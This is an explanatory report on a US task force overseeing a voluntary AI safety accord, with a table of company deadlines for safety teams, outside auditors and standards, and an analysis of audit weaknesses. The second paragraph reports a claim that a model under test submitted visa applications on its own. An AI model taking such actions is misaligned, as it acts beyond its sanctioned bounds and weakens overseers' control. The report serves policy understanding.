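The administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be in mid-February 2027 if the 120 days began when it adopted the charter.

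The task force's first action was a response to an incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Neither the accord nor any federal statute sets a penalty for failing to report, but after the June export controls, developers had reason to believe that the administration could find a way to penalise them.

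In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
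| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These commitments are still voluntary, but they should put auditors inside the leading American developers a year before Illinois's audits begin. The task force can also check them before it reports, because officials don't need technical expertise to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by January.

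Judging the audits will be harder. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and will hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be auditing companies against rules it had helped write. The first audit also has no deadline for completion, so the task force may have to report before seeing a finished audit.
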